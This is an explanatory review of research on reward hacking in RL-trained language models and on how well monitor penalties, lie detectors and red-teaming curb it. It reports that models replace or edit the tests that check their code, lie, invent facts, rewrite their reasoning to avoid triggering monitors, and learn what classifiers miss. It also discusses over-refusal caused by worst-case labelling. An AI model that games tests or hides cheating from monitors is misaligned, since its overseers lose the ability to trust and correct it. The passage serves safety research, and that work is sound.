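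Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor's errors worse. Suppose a coding model cheats on 20% of its tasks and the monitor catches 90% of the cheating, so it flags 18% of tasks. After the model is trained with a penalty, the monitor flags 2%. This could mean that the model has almost stopped cheating, or that it still cheats on 20% of tasks in ways the monitor catches only a tenth of the time.

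*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Here, the model could do so by replacing the function that tested its code. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned another 3, and in the standard setting a flag subtracted 3.

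Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. Cheating then scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and receives a false flag 10% of the time, so it scores more on average, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. But if all the monitor's misses share some feature, a model that learns to produce this feature can cheat and score 3.5 points every time.

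The researchers tested two realistic monitors: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a larger language model that judged the output. With a penalty from either monitor, most of the ten runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better at both 90% and 70% accuracy, although the realistic monitors had been at least as accurate before training. By the calculation above, cheating still scores higher than not cheating with a 70% monitor (1.4 points against 0.65), so the realistic monitors evidently gave very little protection.

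In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found a similar gap between random and learned misses. They used a lie detector to help label training examples, valuing an undetected lie at 2, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector missed lies at random, honesty would have the higher expected value as long as the detector caught more than a third of lies. In the experiments, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

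Models lied much less when the detector caught more lies. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, one GRPO model lied in only 8% of its answers. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. They learned from fixed pairs of responses instead of trying out their own, so they had fewer opportunities to discover what the detector missed.

A model's written reasoning can change in the same way. Baker and co-authors at OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning then changed to avoid triggering the monitor.

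### A failure measure kept out of training

A penalty baseline for a language model therefore needs a measure of failure that isn't used in training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* how much difference this can make. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. They used a separate language model, GPT-5.4, to check the passing solutions for cheating, and 12 hidden tests per problem to check whether those solutions worked.

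Their monitor reads the internal states the model produces while writing code. They compared it with a self-report monitor, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the resulting internal state. The table gives the share of passing solutions that cheated in one of their training set-ups, with 16 seeds per setting.

| Penalty weight λ | New monitor | Self-report monitor |
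|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% |

A cheating solution that passes and gets the highest monitor score earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure earns 0, so the reward favors honest failure only when λ exceeds 1. Testing only λ = 0.5 would have made the new monitor look useless and the self-report monitor clearly better, while testing only λ = 10 would have shown little difference.

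The hidden tests confirm that the improvement was real. In runs with strong penalties, 16–17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty. This is better evidence than GPT-5.4's verdicts, because the researchers trained their monitor on its labels. The high rate of cheating without a penalty was partly due to the prompts, which told the model to pass the visible tests "by any means necessary".

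Jiang and colleagues then used a simple text classifier, based on which words appear in the files, as the penalty. At first it rated a cheating solution as more suspicious than an honest one 96% of the time. By step 240 it did so 14% of the time, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The classifier gave 339 of the 344 cheating solutions a score below 0.5, while the new monitor, which was not used in that run, flagged 96% of them.

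A second monitor can also fail. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the model had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. An evaluation that uses a different language model may therefore miss many of the same errors. Hidden tests and human checks are better where they exist, and researchers can at least apply them to a random sample of outputs, including those that no monitor flagged.

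### A simple classifier that changed the verdict

The text classifier's failure may not be a reason to monitor a model's internal states, even though the model learned to fool a monitor that read only its files. Jiang and colleagues tested another simple classifier that reads only the files. It uses 22 features, mostly about the structure of the code and the tests, along with signs that a solution contains the expected answers. With this classifier as a penalty, the cheating rate was 1.2%, and the model did not learn to evade it within 240 steps.

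The best version of the new monitor left 1.5%. The two figures may cover different stretches of training, so we can't tell from them which penalty was better. They are still evidence against the conclusion that a monitor must read internal states to keep working during training. In this environment, looking at how the code worked instead of which words it used was enough.

The task may explain some of the simple classifier's success. The model had edited the tests in 98% of the cheating examples where it could, and this is easy to spot from the files. The input GPT-5.4 used to label the examples also included much of the same structural information. The new monitor can still raise an alarm before the model finishes writing, and combining it with the 22 features made detection slightly more accurate than using the features alone. If the text classifier had been the only file-based penalty,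 the case for internal states would have seemed much stronger than the evidence supports.

### Other remedies for reward hacking

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole. Wong and colleagues trained a model in an environment without it and used that model's performance as a reference, much like the informed agent in a new problem. This shows how well the model can learn the task when it can't cheat, but designers can only close loopholes they know about.

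Using easier training problems also reduced reward hacking. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Honest attempts succeed more often on easy problems, so cheating has less of an advantage.

The design of the penalty mattered just as much. Small penalties didn't stop the cheating. With the largest weight and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. On another task, the model wrote short biographies and learned to invent facts because the reward favoured detail. A plain penalty from a judge had no effect, but a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier subjects together cut the rate of invented facts by 86 percentage points. Anyone who used the plain penalty as a baseline for a new remedy would have badly underestimated what penalties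 can do.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a method that needs no monitor. It penalises changes in the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, but not for the response. Hack rates stayed under 3% on three tasks where standard training reached up to 100%. This comparison is only with training that ignores cheating, not with a well-designed penalty.

Researchers comparing these remedies should also check for failures outside the task. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic, which found that models can become more broadly misaligned when they learn reward hacking. Researchers can't tell from the cheating rate alone whether a penalty that reduces cheating on code also prevents this broader misalignment.

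### The missing uncertainty set

A worst-case robust controller is only as good as its uncertainty set, which for a language model would have to contain every prompt and situation the model might face. This is difficult mainly because nobody has a model of how a response changes when a user rewords a request, adds a document or continues the conversation for another hour. The number of prompts matters less. Engineers can handle a range of car widths, which contains infinitely many values, because they know how width affects a turn.

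Even a complete list of prompts would leave out the circumstances outside the text, which also affect how much harm a response does. The same explanation of how a lock works may help a novelist or a burglar, and the same command may be harmless on a test computer but disastrous on a hospital's.

Researchers can write down some smaller sets, such as certain alterations to a prompt's text. Pandit and colleagues describe SmoothLLM, a defence with a mathematical guarantee against these alterations. The guarantee does not cover the meaning of a request, so someone can ask for the same harmful thing in a different way.

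In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues first stated their requirement for every response to every prompt, then replaced it with a limit on the average because the original was too hard to guarantee. Pandit and colleagues also limit the average, arguing that enforcing the limit on every response would make training brittle.

However, their labels include one worst-case assumption, which is that a response is unsafe if it could help someone do harm, whatever the user says the purpose is. This is max-min reasoning about the user, and it has the usual drawback. If the set of possible users includes a malicious one for every question, the safest policy refuses every question whose answer such a person could misuse, including questions from novelists and locksmiths.

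A language model that refuses every request on a list of sensitive topics is a useful cautious baseline. A model trained with a new method should answer more harmless requests than this baseline without answering more harmful ones. Even the baseline can answer a harmful request if the request doesn't appear to belong to a listed topic.

### Training and testing against attacks

The nearest substitute for a worst-case calculation is red-teaming, in which people or programs search for failures. From the second round onward, Dai and colleagues attacked their own model and added the successful prompts to its training data. They kept a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase for evaluation. Training on successful attacks protects the model only against attacks similar to those already found, as with a robot trained against a learned adversary.

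The later jailbreak test suggests how limited that protection can be. Safe RLHF had a harmful response rate of 2.45% on its own evaluation prompts, but the Safe RLHF model in Pandit and colleagues' test gave unsafe responses to 82% of the 120 jailbreaks. The two figures come from different judges and prompts, so they aren't exactly comparable, but nobody could have predicted the second from the first.

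An average failure rate is also less reassuring when failures come from an attacker who can keep searching for weaknesses, rather than from the kind of disturbances a robot faces. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In a fair comparison, attackers should know how each defence works, including the simple baselines, and have equal time to adapt to it. A fixed list of prompts collected by attacking an older model will tend to favour the newer one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested adaptive attacks on their monitor, and Pandit and colleagues accept that their models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve. If the strongest known attack fails, that is good evidence that the defence resists that attack, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how well the next one will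 do.
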